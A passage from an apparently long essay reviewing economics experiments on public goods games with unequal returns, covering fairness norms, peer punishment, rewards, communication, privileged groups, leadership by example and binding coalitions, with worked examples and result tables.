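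influence = (1 − r) / [(1 − r) + r(N − 1)]

where r is the marginal return and N is the number of players. The top of the fraction is the most a player can lose by giving everything, as a share of the endowment. The bottom adds the most that the player can gain from the others.

One experiment tested whether players' influence over their own earnings affects learning. People put money into a "black box" without knowing that they were in a public goods game or that other players affected their earnings. In groups of three with a return of 0.4, where influence was 43%, contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds. Influence was 11% when the return was 0.8 and 12% when the group had twelve members, and in both cases people were still contributing just over half at the end. In the 237 published games, contributions also fell faster where players had more influence.

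In Reuben and Riedl's mixed groups, the formula gives 14% for the high-valuation player and 33% for the others. If players learn from their own earnings, high-valuation players should therefore keep contributing for longer, even if they are just as selfish as the others. An experimenter who saw this difference in contributions could easily mistake slow learning for goodwill.

No such gap opened up, since both types' contributions declined at about the same rate. This is weak evidence against learning from one's own earnings as the main cause, but seven groups are too few to settle the question. Players also saw their groupmates' earnings after each round and could learn from them, and Burton-Chellew and West found that influence matters less when players can see those earnings. In a uniform group, whoever gives less always earns more. Comparing earnings can be misleading in a mixed group,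 because the high-valuation player can give the most and still earn the most. For example, if that player gives 10 tokens and the others give 8 each, the high-valuation player earns 29.5 and the others earn 25.

### The missing test

No published experiment seems to estimate how a high-valuation player's contribution in one round depends on what groupmates gave in the round before. The claim that these players cut back because others free-ride is therefore an inference from two separate bodies of evidence. Experiments on matching show that most people give less when others do, and the Konstanz tables extend this to people who imagine having a high return. Experiments with repeated rounds show that high-valuation players' contributions fall in mixed groups. Both findings are reasonably well supported, and together they make the claim likely.

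To test whether reciprocity leads high-valuation players to cut their contributions, an experimenter could randomly match them with groupmates who had given a lot or a little in an earlier game, and tell them which. If reciprocity is the cause, those matched with low contributors should cut back sooner. The experimenter would need to do the same with low-valuation players to find out whether a higher return makes people more patient. Comparing each high-valuation player's contribution with what the others gave a round earlier in existing mixed groups would not be enough, because the others were partly responding to that same player.

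### When productivity changes every round

Contributions do not fall in every experiment with unequal players. In *Heterogeneous productivity stabilizes public good contributions under certainty, uncertainty and ambiguity*, Dorner, Tucker and Hassan (2024) found that contributions held steady when some players' tokens were worth more to the whole group than others'. An earlier version of the study, *A veil of ignorance* (2020), reports that 220 people at the University of Waikato in New Zealand played ten rounds in fixed groups of four. In the uniform groups, each token paid every member 0.6. In the unequal groups that knew their productivity, each token from two of the members paid everyone 0.9, and each token from the other two paid everyone 0.3. A computer redrew these roles each round.

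Average contributions in the uniform groups fell from 12.2 tokens out of 20 to 7.3. In the unequal groups, they started at around 10 and ended higher than in the uniform groups. Members gave almost 7 tokens more in rounds when their productivity was high. Contributions were also fairly stable in two other versions where players learned their productivity only after choosing how much to contribute.

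The evidence for greater stability is weaker than this suggests. In the 2020 version, contributions fell by an estimated 0.51 tokens per round in the uniform groups, a statistically significant decline, and by 0.24 in the unequal groups that knew their productivity, which was not significant. But the difference between these estimates is smaller than its margin of error, and the 2020 version contains no direct test of it. Average contributions across all rounds were about the same in both types of group.

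Even if the effect is real, it may not carry over to valuations. A token from a high-productivity player costs the giver 0.1 and brings the other three members 2.7 in total, while one from a low-productivity player costs 0.7 and brings them 0.9. A high-valuation player's token is also cheaper to give, but it brings the others less than a low-valuation player's token does. Equal contributions also lead to equal earnings when only productivity differs, because everyone receives the same amount from the project, but not when valuations differ.

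Uncertainty about one's return does not by itself seem to stop the decline in contributions. *Does Uncertainty Deter Provision of Public Goods?* (Boulu-Reshef, Brott and Zylbersztejn, 2017) studies players who chose how much to contribute without knowing what they or anyone else would get back from the project. Their contributions fell over time much as they did when returns were fixed in advance.

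Redrawing roles may matter more. Tan (2008), whose design Dorner and colleagues adapted, used the same two productivity levels but kept each player's level fixed, and contributions were low and declining. Dorner and colleagues suspect that people cooperate more steadily when they don't know their next role. Palfrey and Prisbrey's players, who received a new value for a kept token every round, also showed little decline. But most differences in valuation persist from year to year, as they do for a household by the river, so fixed roles are the better model for them.

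## Testing fairness rules and punishment in unequal groups

When valuations stay the same from round to round, members of a mixed group have to settle how much each should give. Equal contributions don't bring equal earnings in such a group, so players who all want to be fair can still disagree about what a fair share is. If they can fine one another, they may fine people who believe they have done their part.

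### Equal contributions or equal earnings

Under the equal-contributions rule, everyone gives the same amount. Under the equal-earnings rule, those who benefit more give enough more to equalise earnings. How much more depends on the returns. In the group with 20 tokens each and returns of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.50, let the high-valuation player give h and each low-valuation player give l. The project then receives h + 2l, and earnings are equal when:

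20 − h + 0.75(h + 2l) = 20 − l + 0.50(h + 2l)

The high-valuation player gets 0.25(h + 2l) more out of the project than each of the others, and must give that much more to cancel the advantage. So h − l = 0.25(h + 2l), which simplifies to 0.75h = 1.5l, or h = 2l, meaning the high-valuation player has to give twice as much as each of the others.

A third rule, between the other two, sets contributions in proportion to returns, so the high-valuation player gives 1.5 times as much as a low-valuation player. The table shows what players earn when they follow each rule and the high-valuation player gives everything.

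| Rule | High-valuation player gives | Each low-valuation player gives | High-valuation player earns | Each low-valuation player earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal contributions | 20 | 20 | 45 | 30 | 105 |
| In proportion to returns | 20 | 13.3 | 35 | 30 | 95 |
| Equal earnings | 20 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 90 |

The low-valuation players earn 30 tokens under all three rules, because when both give one more token, each gets back 0.50 from each of the two tokens and breaks even. In a move from equal contributions to equal earnings, the high-valuation player therefore loses 15 tokens and the others gain nothing. Low-valuation players who prefer the equal-earnings outcome in this table must care about equality itself.

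### What outsiders call fair

Reuben and Riedl asked 225 students in Amsterdam who had not played the game to judge it as neutral arbitrators. Each student read the instructions for one kind of group and said how much each member ought to give. Full contribution by everyone was the most common answer for every kind of group, but 59% of students gave it for uniform groups, compared with 50% and 39% for two kinds of group with unequal endowments and 31% for groups with unequal returns.

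In a uniform group, full contributions achieve both a large total and equal earnings, so people judging the group don't have to choose between the two. To learn which rule people use otherwise, Reuben and Riedl also asked what two members should give if the third gives less than everything. For uniform groups, 74% of the answers were equal contributions. For groups with unequal returns, 29% of the answers equalised earnings, 24% were in proportion to returns, 16% were equal contributions, and 31% fitted none of the rules.

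These percentages are rough, since only 39 students judged uniform groups and 62 judged groups with unequal returns. But none of the students stood to gain from any of the rules, so self-interest can't explain why they disagreed.

### Adding punishment

Reuben and Riedl also ran the game with peer punishment, which means paying to reduce another group member's earnings. After each round of contributions, players could assign up to 10 punishment points to each of the others. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. Players learned the total points they had received, but not who had assigned them. Ten groups had unequal returns and eleven were uniform.

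Even light punishment can make free-riding unprofitable in this game. A high-valuation player gains 0.25 by keeping a token, so an extra twelfth of a punishment point for each token kept is enough to cancel the gain. A low-valuation player gains 0.50, so canceling it takes a sixth of a point. But punishing also reduces the punisher's own earnings, so if everyone is selfish and knows when the game ends, nobody punishes or contributes.

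In practice, many players did punish, and contributions no longer declined over the rounds. These are the average contributions out of 20 tokens:

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform groups, return of 0.50 | 4.21 | 16.22 |
| Low-valuation players in mixed groups | 8.63 | 12.21 |
| High-valuation players in mixed groups | 9.87 | 14.59 |

Punishment raised contributions much more in uniform groups than in mixed ones. Mixed groups contributed about twice as much as uniform groups when punishment was unavailable, but a fifth less when it was available. The increase among low-valuation players was not quite significant (p = 0.074). Mixed groups had less room to improve, but that doesn't explain why they ended up contributing less than uniform groups.

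High-valuation players gave about 1.2 times as much as their groupmates, which is much closer to equal contributions than to equal earnings. The difference in contributions between the types was significant in the last five rounds but not over all ten. Punishment was not concentrated on either type. In an average round, a low-valuation player assigned 0.69 points to the high-valuation player and 0.45 to the other low-valuation player, while the high-valuation player assigned 0.71 to each of the others. None of these differences was significant.

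Groups differed in ways the averages don't show. Everyone contributed fully in at least five rounds in four of the ten mixed groups and in a similar share of the uniform groups (five of eleven). In these successful groups, punishment cost a player 1.13 tokens for each token withheld in mixed groups and 1.74 in uniform ones. Both amounts are far more than the player gained by keeping the token.

### Which rule each type enforced

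In the other six mixed groups, Reuben and Riedl estimated what each type of player punished. They assumed that player i punishes player j more heavily the further j falls short of some multiple of i's own contribution, and estimated the multiple that best fitted the data. The shortfall is:

μc_i − (1 − μ)c_j

Player i expects j to give the same amount as i when μ is 0.50, and twice as much when μ is two-thirds. The estimates also allowed for players who punished anyone who did not give everything.

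The best estimate of μ was 0.49 when high-valuation players punished low-valuation ones, which corresponds almost exactly to equal contributions. It was 0.67 when low-valuation players punished the high-valuation one, which corresponds almost exactly to equal earnings. Each type therefore enforced the rule that required it to contribute less.

Suppose the high-valuation player gives 12 tokens and the others give 8 each, which is close to the averages in these six groups. By the high-valuation player's standard, the others should each have given 12, so each is 4 tokens short. By the others' standard, the high-valuation player should have given 16 and is also 4 tokens short. Both sides have a reason to punish, although everyone may believe they gave more than their share.

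Reuben and Riedl suggest that some players may see a high return as something they deserve rather than as an obligation to give more. Few people, for instance, expect those who would benefit most from cancer research to donate the most to it.

Six groups are very little evidence for this pattern, and it weakened when Reuben and Riedl included all ten. In that analysis, low-valuation players seemed to expect something closer to equal contributions from the high-valuation player. In groups with unequal endowments, richer and poorer players enforced the same rule. They enforced contributions in proportion to endowments when the richer player could contribute up to 40 tokens and the others up to 20. When nobody could contribute more than 20, they enforced equal contributions, even though the richer player then earned almost twice as much.

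### Sorting people by their views

Reuben and Riedl could only infer disagreement from how people punished. Otten and colleagues instead measured people's views and used them to decide who played with whom. Their 192 participants in Utrecht played with the same returns, endowments and punishment costs. Before learning which return they would have, each participant said how much every member of such a group should give.

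Almost every answer lay between equal contributions and equal earnings. Three answers were especially common, each with about a fifth of participants:

- everyone gives 20 tokens
- the high-valuation player gives 20 and the others 10
- the high-valuation player gives 15 and the others 10

Otten and colleagues then formed 64 groups of three. In some sessions they put like-minded people together, and in others each group had one member who disagreed with the other two. They measured disagreement by comparing members' views on how much more the high-valuation player should give than the others. The most distant views in a group differed by 1.2 tokens on average in the agreeing groups and by 7.7 in the disagreeing ones. Participants didn't know their groupmates' views or how the researchers had formed the groups.

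Disagreement did not reduce cooperation. The disagreeing groups gave 0.6 tokens more per person, well within the margin of error. Treating each group as one observation, the standard error is about 1 token, so the data are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 1.4 tokens, or 7% of the endowment, though a smaller fall is possible. The two kinds of group also did not clearly differ in how much they punished.

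High-valuation players gave 15.74 tokens on average and the others 12.93, a ratio of 1.22, which is almost the same as the 1.19 in Reuben and Riedl's experiment. Because it comes from 64 groups, this result is some of the best evidence that high-valuation players give more than their groupmates when players can punish. It is also good evidence that the difference is far too small to equalise earnings.

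Participants' views about appropriate contributions help explain why these groups did not contribute fully. On average, participants said that the high-valuation player should give 15.76 tokens and the others 11.92 each, or 39.6 in total. The groups gave about 41.6, slightly more than that total but only two-thirds of what they could have given.

Groups whose members favoured higher contributions also gave more, with an average correlation of 0.66 over the ten rounds. So high-valuation players may hold back partly because many people think full contributions would be unfair, not just because they are selfish or fear free-riders. The correlation doesn't prove this, since generous people may both recommend more and give more.

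### Do players favour the rule that suits them?

Otten and colleagues found little sign of self-serving views of fairness, which seems to contradict what Reuben and Riedl inferred from punishment. The answers players gave before the game can't test for such views, because nobody yet knew their own return. After the game, high-valuation players thought their own type should give 3.4 tokens more than low-valuation players, while low-valuation players thought the gap should be 4.8 tokens. This difference is in the self-serving direction, but the two types did not differ significantly in how much they thought either type should give.

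Participants in Utrecht were also more tolerant when punishing. They punished low-valuation players very little if those players gave at least 10 tokens, the amount that equalises earnings when the high-valuation player gives 20. They did punish high-valuation players who gave only 10. Participants seem to have accepted contributions that fitted either rule, including the one they did not favour.

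The two studies' methods partly explain why their results differ. Reuben and Riedl compared the target's contribution with the punisher's own. Otten and colleagues looked only at how punishment varied with the target's contribution, so they could have missed players who punish others only for giving less than they do. But Reuben and Riedl's clearest evidence comes from groups that had failed to reach full contributions, and these may be the groups whose members disagreed most. Some players probably enforce the rule that suits them, but most mixed groups probably do not split over which rule to enforce.

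Self-serving views were easier to detect when more money depended on the rule. *Normative conflict and the limits of self-governance in heterogeneous populations* (Gangadharan, Nikiforakis and Villeval, 2017) studied groups of six in Lyon in which three members had a return of 0.4 and three had 0.2. After the game, players rated their agreement with each rule from 1 to 7. Low-valuation players rated the equal-earnings rule clearly higher than high-valuation players did (5.11 against 4.09). High-valuation players rated the equal-contributions rule higher than low-valuation players did (4.19 against 3.49), but this difference was only marginally significant.

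Equal earnings require the high-valuation members of these groups to give four times as much as the others. If they give 20 tokens and the others give 5, everyone earns 30. If everyone gives 20, the high-valuation members earn 48 and the others 24. Low-valuation players in Lyon therefore earn 6 tokens more a round under the equal-earnings rule than when everyone gives 20. In the three-person groups, the choice of rule makes no difference to their earnings when the high-valuation player gives everything. The high returns in Lyon also went to the half of players who did better at an encryption task, which may have made them feel entitled to keep the benefit.

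### What punishment costs

Punishment can raise contributions and still reduce a group's total earnings. Each punishment point removes 4 tokens from those earnings, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target, while each extra token contributed adds 0.50 tokens in a uniform group and 0.75 in a mixed group. Reuben and Riedl's averages are detailed enough to compare the gains from higher contributions with the losses from punishment. The amounts below are in tokens per group per round.

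| | Gain from higher contributions | Cost of punishment | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform groups, all ten rounds | 18.0 | 12.2 | +5.8 |
| Uniform groups, last five rounds | 22.0 | 9.6 | +12.4 |
| Mixed groups, all ten rounds | 8.9 | 14.8 | −5.9 |
| Mixed groups, last five rounds | 13.2 | 13.6 | −0.4 |

In uniform groups, punishment paid for itself, and its cost fell over the rounds. In mixed groups, it lost money over the ten rounds but roughly broke even in the second half. These figures slightly overstate the cost, because punishment could not push the target's earnings below zero. They also depend on only seven mixed groups without punishment. Reuben and Riedl themselves found no significant increase in earnings from punishment, though earnings rose over time with punishment and fell without it. In a longer game, punishment might have produced a net gain in mixed groups.

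Retaliation can make punishment even more expensive. In both of these three-person experiments, players didn't know who had punished them, so they couldn't easily hit back at the right person. Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012), in *Normative conflict and feuds*, studied groups in which players could retaliate. They compared groups whose members had different returns, and so had reason to disagree about fair contributions, with groups whose members had equal returns. Punishment was much more likely to provoke counter-punishment when returns were unequal, and this could lead to a feud, in which each fine was revenge for the last.

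According to the 2011 working paper, the possibility of feuds sustained cooperation, but the cost of feuding cancelled out everything the group gained from cooperating. As Gangadharan and colleagues describe the experiment, high-valuation members tried to enforce the contributions that maximised the group's total, while low-valuation members tried to enforce equality. This matches the pattern in Reuben and Riedl's six groups.

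This also helps reconcile the feuds with the results from Utrecht. Otten and colleagues measured how disagreement affects contributions when players cannot tell whom to retaliate against. Nikiforakis and colleagues let players retaliate and found that the damage was mainly to earnings. Disagreement may therefore have little effect on contributions but make them much more expensive to enforce. An experimenter who reports only contributions would miss most of this cost. People outside the laboratory often know who has penalised them, so the experiment with feuds is probably the better guide to what punishment costs there.

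### Punishment or reward

If punishment is costly, a group might do better to reward members who contribute. In *Carrots and sticks*, Chen (2022) compared rewards and punishment in groups whose members had unequal returns. Depending on the version of the game, members could pay either to reward or to punish one another. Rewards raised contributions and efficiency, but punishment did not raise either.

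Chen attributes the difference to which members were willing to reward and which were willing to punish. Members of both types rewarded cooperators. But high-valuation members also punished people who had cooperated, which is known as antisocial punishment, while low-valuation members refrained from punishing one another. Low-valuation members, who had the least reason to give, therefore faced little pressure from their own type to contribute, and cooperators risked undeserved fines.

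Other experiments produced results more favorable to punishment. Peng (2022), in *Punishment mechanisms and cooperation in public goods games*, compared fines that each member imposed individually with fines that required a majority vote. When returns were unequal, the two promoted cooperation about equally well. In uniform groups, voting offered a way to reduce antisocial punishment. Peng warns that antisocial punishment remains a problem under either procedure.

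These experiments suggest that punishment usually raises contributions in groups with unequal returns, but less reliably than in uniform groups. Punishment may also be less reliable when endowments are unequal. *Endowment heterogeneity and peer punishment in a public good experiment* reports that punishment increased contributions when endowments were equal but not when they were unequal, a less favourable result than Reuben and Riedl's.

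### Letting groups talk

Players who disagree about fair shares might only need a chance to discuss them. Gangadharan and colleagues let some groups communicate and let all groups use rewards. Their 246 participants played 20 rounds in fixed groups of six, with 20 tokens each per round. Everyone in the uniform groups had a return of 0.3. Returns in the mixed groups were 0.4 or 0.2, which also averaged 0.3, so each token produced the same total gain in both types of group.

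After each round of contributions, players could assign reward points, each of which cost the sender 0.5 tokens and brought the recipient 1.5. Some groups could also chat before rounds 1, 6, 11 and 16. These are the average contributions out of 20:

| | Without chat | With chat |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform groups | 5.37 | 19.57 |
| Mixed groups | 6.97 | 14.02 |
| High-valuation members of mixed groups | 9.53 | 17.27 |
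| Low-valuation members of mixed groups | 4.40 | 10.76 |

Rewards without chat did not keep contributions up in either kind of group. This seems to conflict with Chen's result, but Gangadharan and colleagues ran no version without rewards, so they can't say how much lower contributions would have been without them. They also gave players new identifying numbers each round, which made it hard to return a favour.

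Talking helped both kinds of group, but the increase was only about half as large in mixed groups. Of the 17 mixed groups that could talk, 16 settled on a rule with positive contributions and kept to it, while cooperation collapsed in the other, so the smaller increase was not due to a failure to agree. In four of the 16, everyone gave everything. Six chose the equal-earnings rule, with 20 tokens from each high-valuation member and 5 from each of the others. Gangadharan and colleagues classify the remaining six as compromises, although in one of these the low-valuation members typically gave nothing.

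The mixed groups mostly chose equality over higher total earnings. The average player earned 39.5 tokens a round in mixed groups with chat and 46.4 in uniform ones. Punishment might not have closed this gap, because most of these mixed groups were already following a rule their members had agreed on.

Rewards could have removed the conflict if everyone had contributed everything and the high-valuation members had then used reward points to compensate the others. Gangadharan and colleagues calculate that this would have brought each player about 43 tokens a round. But groups rarely discussed compensation, and low-valuation members received no more reward points than high-valuation members did.

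Compensation was less attractive because no player could gain more than 20 tokens a round from rewards. If a group followed the equal-earnings rule and rewarded every member up to that limit, each player would also have earned about 43 tokens, so the group had little to gain from a more complicated scheme. The six groups that chose the rule came close, with both types typically earning between 40 and 43 tokens.

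In the four groups where everyone gave everything, high-valuation members typically earned 58 to 61 tokens a round and low-valuation members 30 to 37. A low-valuation member would have been better off in a group that chose equal earnings, unless these groups had offered much more compensation than they did.

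## Testing whether one strongly interested player can carry or lead the group

In the mixed groups that could punish or talk, even the member who valued the project most lost money on each token they gave. In what Olson called a privileged group, one member has a return above 1 on each token, and so gains by giving even if nobody else does.

Take a group with returns of 1.2, 0.3 and 0.3 and 20 tokens each:

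| Who gives all 20 tokens | High-valuation player earns | Each low-valuation player earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Only the high-valuation player | 24 | 26 | 76 |
| Everybody | 72 | 18 | 108 |

A high-valuation player who gives alone gains 4 tokens but ends up 2 tokens behind each of the others, because each token given earns the giver a net 0.2 and each groupmate 0.3. A lone giver falls behind whenever their return per token, before subtracting the token given, exceeds a groupmate's by less than 1.

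Someone who hates falling behind might therefore refuse to make a profitable contribution. In Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion, a giver in this group gains 0.2 and falls 0.1 behind each groupmate, so they would refuse only if a, the weight on earning less than others, were above 2, which is a very strong dislike. But if the returns are 1.10, 0.50 and 0.50, the giver gains 0.1 per token and falls 0.4 behind each groupmate, so a weight above 0.25 is enough.

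If everyone contributes everything, the low-valuation players earn 18 tokens each, less than if no one had contributed. The group's total is much higher, but these players have no reason to agree to full contributions unless the high-valuation player compensates them.

### What the strongly interested player gave

In *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, Reuben and Riedl (2008) gave one member of each three-person group a return of 1.5 and the other two a return of 0.50. They compared these groups with groups in which every member had a return of 0.50. The 81 participants in Amsterdam stayed in the same groups for ten rounds, and in some groups members could punish one another.

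With these returns, if a high-valuation player gives all 20 tokens and the other two give nothing, all three earn 30 tokens. Each token that player gives raises everyone's earnings by 0.5. Self-interest and concern for the group's total both favour giving all 20, and inequity aversion gives no reason to hold back.

These are the average contributions out of 20 tokens:

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
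|---|---|---|
| High-valuation players | 17.03 | 18.43 |
| Low-valuation players in privileged groups | 4.50 | 9.32 |
| Uniform groups | 4.21 | 15.73 |

Without punishment, the high-valuation player provided about two-thirds of the group's contributions. The low-valuation players gave about as much as people in uniform groups, so having a strongly interested groupmate neither encouraged nor discouraged them. The uniform groups' average of 4.21 matches the one in Reuben and Riedl's experiment on contribution norms, so the two papers probably share those seven groups.

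More surprisingly, high-valuation players did not give all their tokens, although every token they kept cost them money. Reuben and Riedl estimated how high-valuation players in privileged groups respond to what their groupmates gave in the previous round, an estimate that seems to be missing for ordinary dilemmas. High-valuation players gave more after rounds in which the other two had given more (p = 0.033). The estimate comes from only eight high-valuation players, but it is direct evidence that some people with a large stake give less when others free-ride, even when doing so costs them money.

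In the last round, the high-valuation players went back to giving practically everything. If they had held back earlier out of resentment, they should have held back in the last round too. It seems more likely that they were putting pressure on the others, which has no purpose when no rounds remain. Olson doubted that a large member could credibly threaten to cut back. These players did cut back, but the low-valuation players' contributions kept falling anyway.

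### Why punishment worked less well

When groups could punish, low-valuation players in privileged groups gave 4.82 more tokens, while members of uniform groups gave 11.52 more. All three members contributed everything in 35.5% of rounds in uniform groups, but only 6.7% in privileged groups.

Reuben and Riedl trace the difference to how players punished and how their targets responded. High-valuation players' punishment hardly depended on who had given less, except that they rarely punished when everyone had given everything. Low-valuation players punished groupmates who gave less than they did, and in the early rounds they also seemed to punish the high-valuation player just for having the high return. After being punished, low-valuation players who had given nothing raised their contributions only about half as much as their counterparts in uniform groups.

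This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap already existed in the first round, before any punishment. In that round, low-valuation players gave 6.50 tokens, compared with 12.83 for players in uniform groups. The low-valuation players may have thought from the start that they owed less, or expected the others to think so.

Punishment also changed who gained from the project. High-valuation players' earnings rose from 42.01 to 52.38 tokens a round, while low-valuation players' fell from 28.51 to 24.18. The group's average earnings hardly changed. Low-valuation players would have earned 30 tokens if the high-valuation player had given everything, they had given nothing and nobody had punished.

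### Valuing the good more or producing more of it

Kölle compared this kind of privileged group with one in which the strongest member's contributions were worth more to everyone. His 138 participants in Cologne played in groups of three, for ten rounds without punishment and then, unexpectedly, ten rounds with it. In the uniform groups, every member had a return of 0.50. In the second kind, one member had a return of 1.5, as in Amsterdam. In the third, everyone had a return of 0.50, but one member's tokens counted three times, so each token that member contributed returned 1.5 to every member.

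A strong member therefore makes the same profit from giving in both kinds of privileged group, but the effects on the others are very different:

| Who gives the token | Net gain to the giver | Benefit to the others in total |
|---|---|---|
| Member with the high valuation | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Low-valuation groupmate | −0.50 | 2.00 |
| Member with the high productivity | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Less productive groupmate | −0.50 | 1.00 |

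These are the average contributions out of 20 tokens:

| | Uniform groups | Unequal valuations | Unequal productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong member, without punishment | – | 15.93 | 16.19 |
| Other members, without punishment | 9.54 | 6.38 | 12.64 |
| Whole group, without punishment | 9.54 | 9.56 | 13.82 |
| Strong member, with punishment | – | 17.96 | 19.83 |
| Other members, with punishment | 16.53 | 10.27 | 18.41 |
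| Whole group, with punishment | 16.53 | 12.83 | 18.88 |

When nobody could punish, strong members gave about the same in both kinds of privileged group, but the other members gave twice as much when the strong member was productive as when that member valued the good more.

Without punishment, groups with unequal valuations gave as much on average as uniform groups, because the high-valuation member's larger contribution made up for the smaller ones from the other two. They gave less only when players could punish, and that difference fell just short of significance at the 5% level (p = 0.053), so the claim that unequal valuations harmed cooperation needs some qualification. The result also isn't evidence of poisoning of the well, since it was the low-valuation players who gave less than their counterparts in uniform groups.

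The earnings at stake help explain why the others behaved so differently. Suppose the strong member gives everything and the other two are deciding whether to do the same. If both do, their own earnings stay at 30 tokens each with unequal valuations and 50 each with unequal productivity, while the strong member's earnings rise from 30 to 90 in the first case and from 30 to 50 in the second. Giving everything therefore leaves the other two 60 tokens behind the strong member when valuations are unequal, but level with the strong member when productivity is unequal.

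Players' responses to one another fit this account. With unequal valuations, low-valuation players gave more when the other low-valuation player had given more in the previous round, but they did not clearly respond to the high-valuation player. With unequal productivity, the less productive members responded to both groupmates. The experiment cannot show whether the less productive members were only equalising earnings or also returning a larger favour, since a productive member's token brings the others three times as much as a high-valuation member's.

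High-valuation players in Cologne also gave less when the others gave little. Their contributions rose by about 0.34 tokens for each additional token the other two had given on average in the previous round, though this was significant only at the 10% level. Two experiments now suggest this pattern. The low-valuation players hardly responded to the high-valuation player, so the relationship is less likely than usual to reflect that player's influence on them.

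Privileged groups gave similar totals in the two experiments, about 26 tokens a round in Amsterdam and 29 in Cologne. Uniform groups gave about 13 in Amsterdam and 29 in Cologne, so privileged groups gave twice as much as uniform ones in Amsterdam and the same amount in Cologne. One strongly interested member seems to secure a fairly predictable amount of the good, and whether that is more than a uniform group provides depends on how cooperative the uniform group is.

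The two experiments also differ on why punishment is weak. In Cologne, targets responded to punishment about equally in all three kinds of group, but players punished much less consistently when valuations were unequal. In those groups, players punished a groupmate who gave less than they did only 22% of the time, compared with 57% in uniform groups and 73% in groups with unequal productivity. Both experiments found that punishment raises contributions less when valuations are unequal, so that result is better supported than either explanation for it.

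### Do people follow a leader who profits?

Players in these groups all chose at the same time. A strongly interested player might achieve more by giving first and letting the others see it, which researchers call leading by example. But the gift may impress the others less if the giver profits from it.

*Leading with(out) sacrifice?* (Glöckner, Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2011) compared two settings in which one team member had a stronger incentive to contribute than the others. The others responded more strongly when contributing was a sacrifice for that member than when it was profitable regardless of what anyone else did. Similarly, Cappelen and colleagues found that leaders had little influence when they received high pay for leading, and van der Heijden and colleagues found the same when setting a good example cost the leader nothing.

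So people seem to discount a gift when the giver profits from it, but not always. The productive members in Cologne also profited from every token they gave, yet their groupmates gave more in response. People may care less about whether the giver made a sacrifice if the gift leaves them at least as well off as the giver.

Yu and Kocher (2020), in *Leading by example in a public goods experiment with benefit heterogeneity*, studied leaders who lost money by contributing. Their 236 participants in Munich played ten rounds in groups of four, with 20 tokens each. Two members earned 0.8 from each token contributed and two earned 0.4, so giving a token cost a high-valuation leader 0.2 and a low-valuation leader 0.6. In some groups, the experimenters appointed a leader of one type at random each round. In others, anyone could volunteer, and if several did, one was chosen at random.

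| | Average contribution out of 20 |
|---|---|
| No leader | 7.20 |
| Appointed high-valuation leader | 9.17 |
| Appointed low-valuation leader | 8.21 |
| Groups that allowed volunteers, all rounds | 8.38 |
| – rounds with a high-valuation volunteer | 9.12 |
| – rounds with a low-valuation volunteer | 11.18 |
| – rounds with no volunteer | 4.61 |

Groups with either type of appointed leader did not give significantly more than groups without one. Allowing people to volunteer as leader made no significant difference overall either. The high figure for low-valuation volunteers is misleading, because they volunteered mostly in the early rounds, when contributions were higher anyway. Volunteers also tended to be more concerned for others, and groups in which someone volunteers may be more cooperative to begin with.

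Followers responded mainly to leaders of their own type. For each additional token from an appointed high-valuation leader, the other high-valuation member gave about 0.6 tokens more, but each low-valuation member gave only about 0.15 more. Low-valuation followers responded about twice as strongly to a low-valuation leader (0.28 tokens). They may have discounted contributions that required little sacrifice, but this would not explain why high-valuation followers did not respond more to low-valuation leaders, who sacrificed more. Yu and Kocher think followers chose the standard of fairness under which they had to give less.

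These responses also determine whether leaders earn more by giving more. When a high-valuation leader gives one more token, the three followers together give about 0.9 more, which is worth 0.72 to the leader, well above the 0.2 the leader loses by giving the token. If all three followers of a low-valuation leader respond by 0.28, they give 0.84 more in total, which is worth only 0.34 to the leader, less than the 0.6 lost by giving the token.

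Low-valuation players apparently noticed this, as a third of them volunteered to lead in the first round but fewer did so as the game went on. Over all rounds, they volunteered 23% of the time, compared with 39% for high-valuation players. For high-valuation players, leading was better than having no leader but less profitable than following someone else, which may be why more of them did not volunteer.

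Volunteering did not win leaders more support. Low-valuation volunteers gave much more than appointed low-valuation leaders, but their followers did not give significantly more. Rivas and Sutter (2008) had found voluntary leadership much more effective than imposed leadership. Members of their groups had equal returns, so disagreement about fair shares may have weakened the volunteers' example in Munich. Letting members choose the type of leader may not help either. In a similar experiment by Ananyev (2019), most members voted for a high-valuation leader, but leading by example still did not increase cooperation.

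### Committing to give together

A leader who gives first risks giving alone. Players can avoid that risk by agreeing to be bound by a vote, an arrangement Ball, Sarangi and Upadhyay (2025) tested in *Coalitions Improve the Coordination and Provision of Public Goods*. Their players had the same returns but differed in how much they cared about the group's lowest earner. The experimenters created this difference by paying each participant a weighted average of their own earnings and the lowest earner's.

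The 108 participants played in groups of six, with new groupmates every round. Each player had 10 units and could give all or nothing, at a return of either 0.3 or 0.7 for everyone. Players first decided whether to join a coalition, then learned how many had joined. Coalition members voted on whether to give, and the majority's decision bound them all, with a tie counting as a decision to give. Players outside the coalition made their own decisions.

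Let λ be the weight on a player's own earnings and γ the return. If someone else is giving, keeping a unit raises only the player's own earnings, which is worth λ. Giving it raises the player's earnings and the lowest earner's by γ each, so the player does better by giving when λ is no higher than γ. Players with a weight of 0.2 should join and give at both returns, those with 0.5 only at the higher return, and those with 0.8 at neither.

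In a privileged group, a strongly interested member can gain by giving even if nobody else gives. Binding votes can let players who would each lose by giving alone form a coalition that gains in the same way. At a return of 0.7, two members who each give 10 units get back 14 each. At 0.3, it takes four members, who get back 12 each.

Coalition members gave in 94% of cases and outsiders in 24%. In an earlier part of the experiment without coalitions, players gave 55% of the time, and their contributions declined over the rounds. Contributions did not decline once coalitions were possible. Ball and colleagues conclude that coalitions raise contributions by sorting players and assuring them that others will give too.

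The sorting is clear, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The part with coalitions always came second and was the only part in which the experimenters paid players for the lowest earner's income. That payment alone could have increased giving. The 94% figure also covers people who chose to join, many of whom would have been more willing to give than the average player.

Members' votes are better evidence of the fear of giving alone. Only 12% voted to give when they were the sole member of their coalition, compared with 94.7% when all six players had joined. Part of this difference may come from the return, because a higher return makes people more willing both to join and to vote to give.

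## Checking whether AI labs and states fit the experimental game

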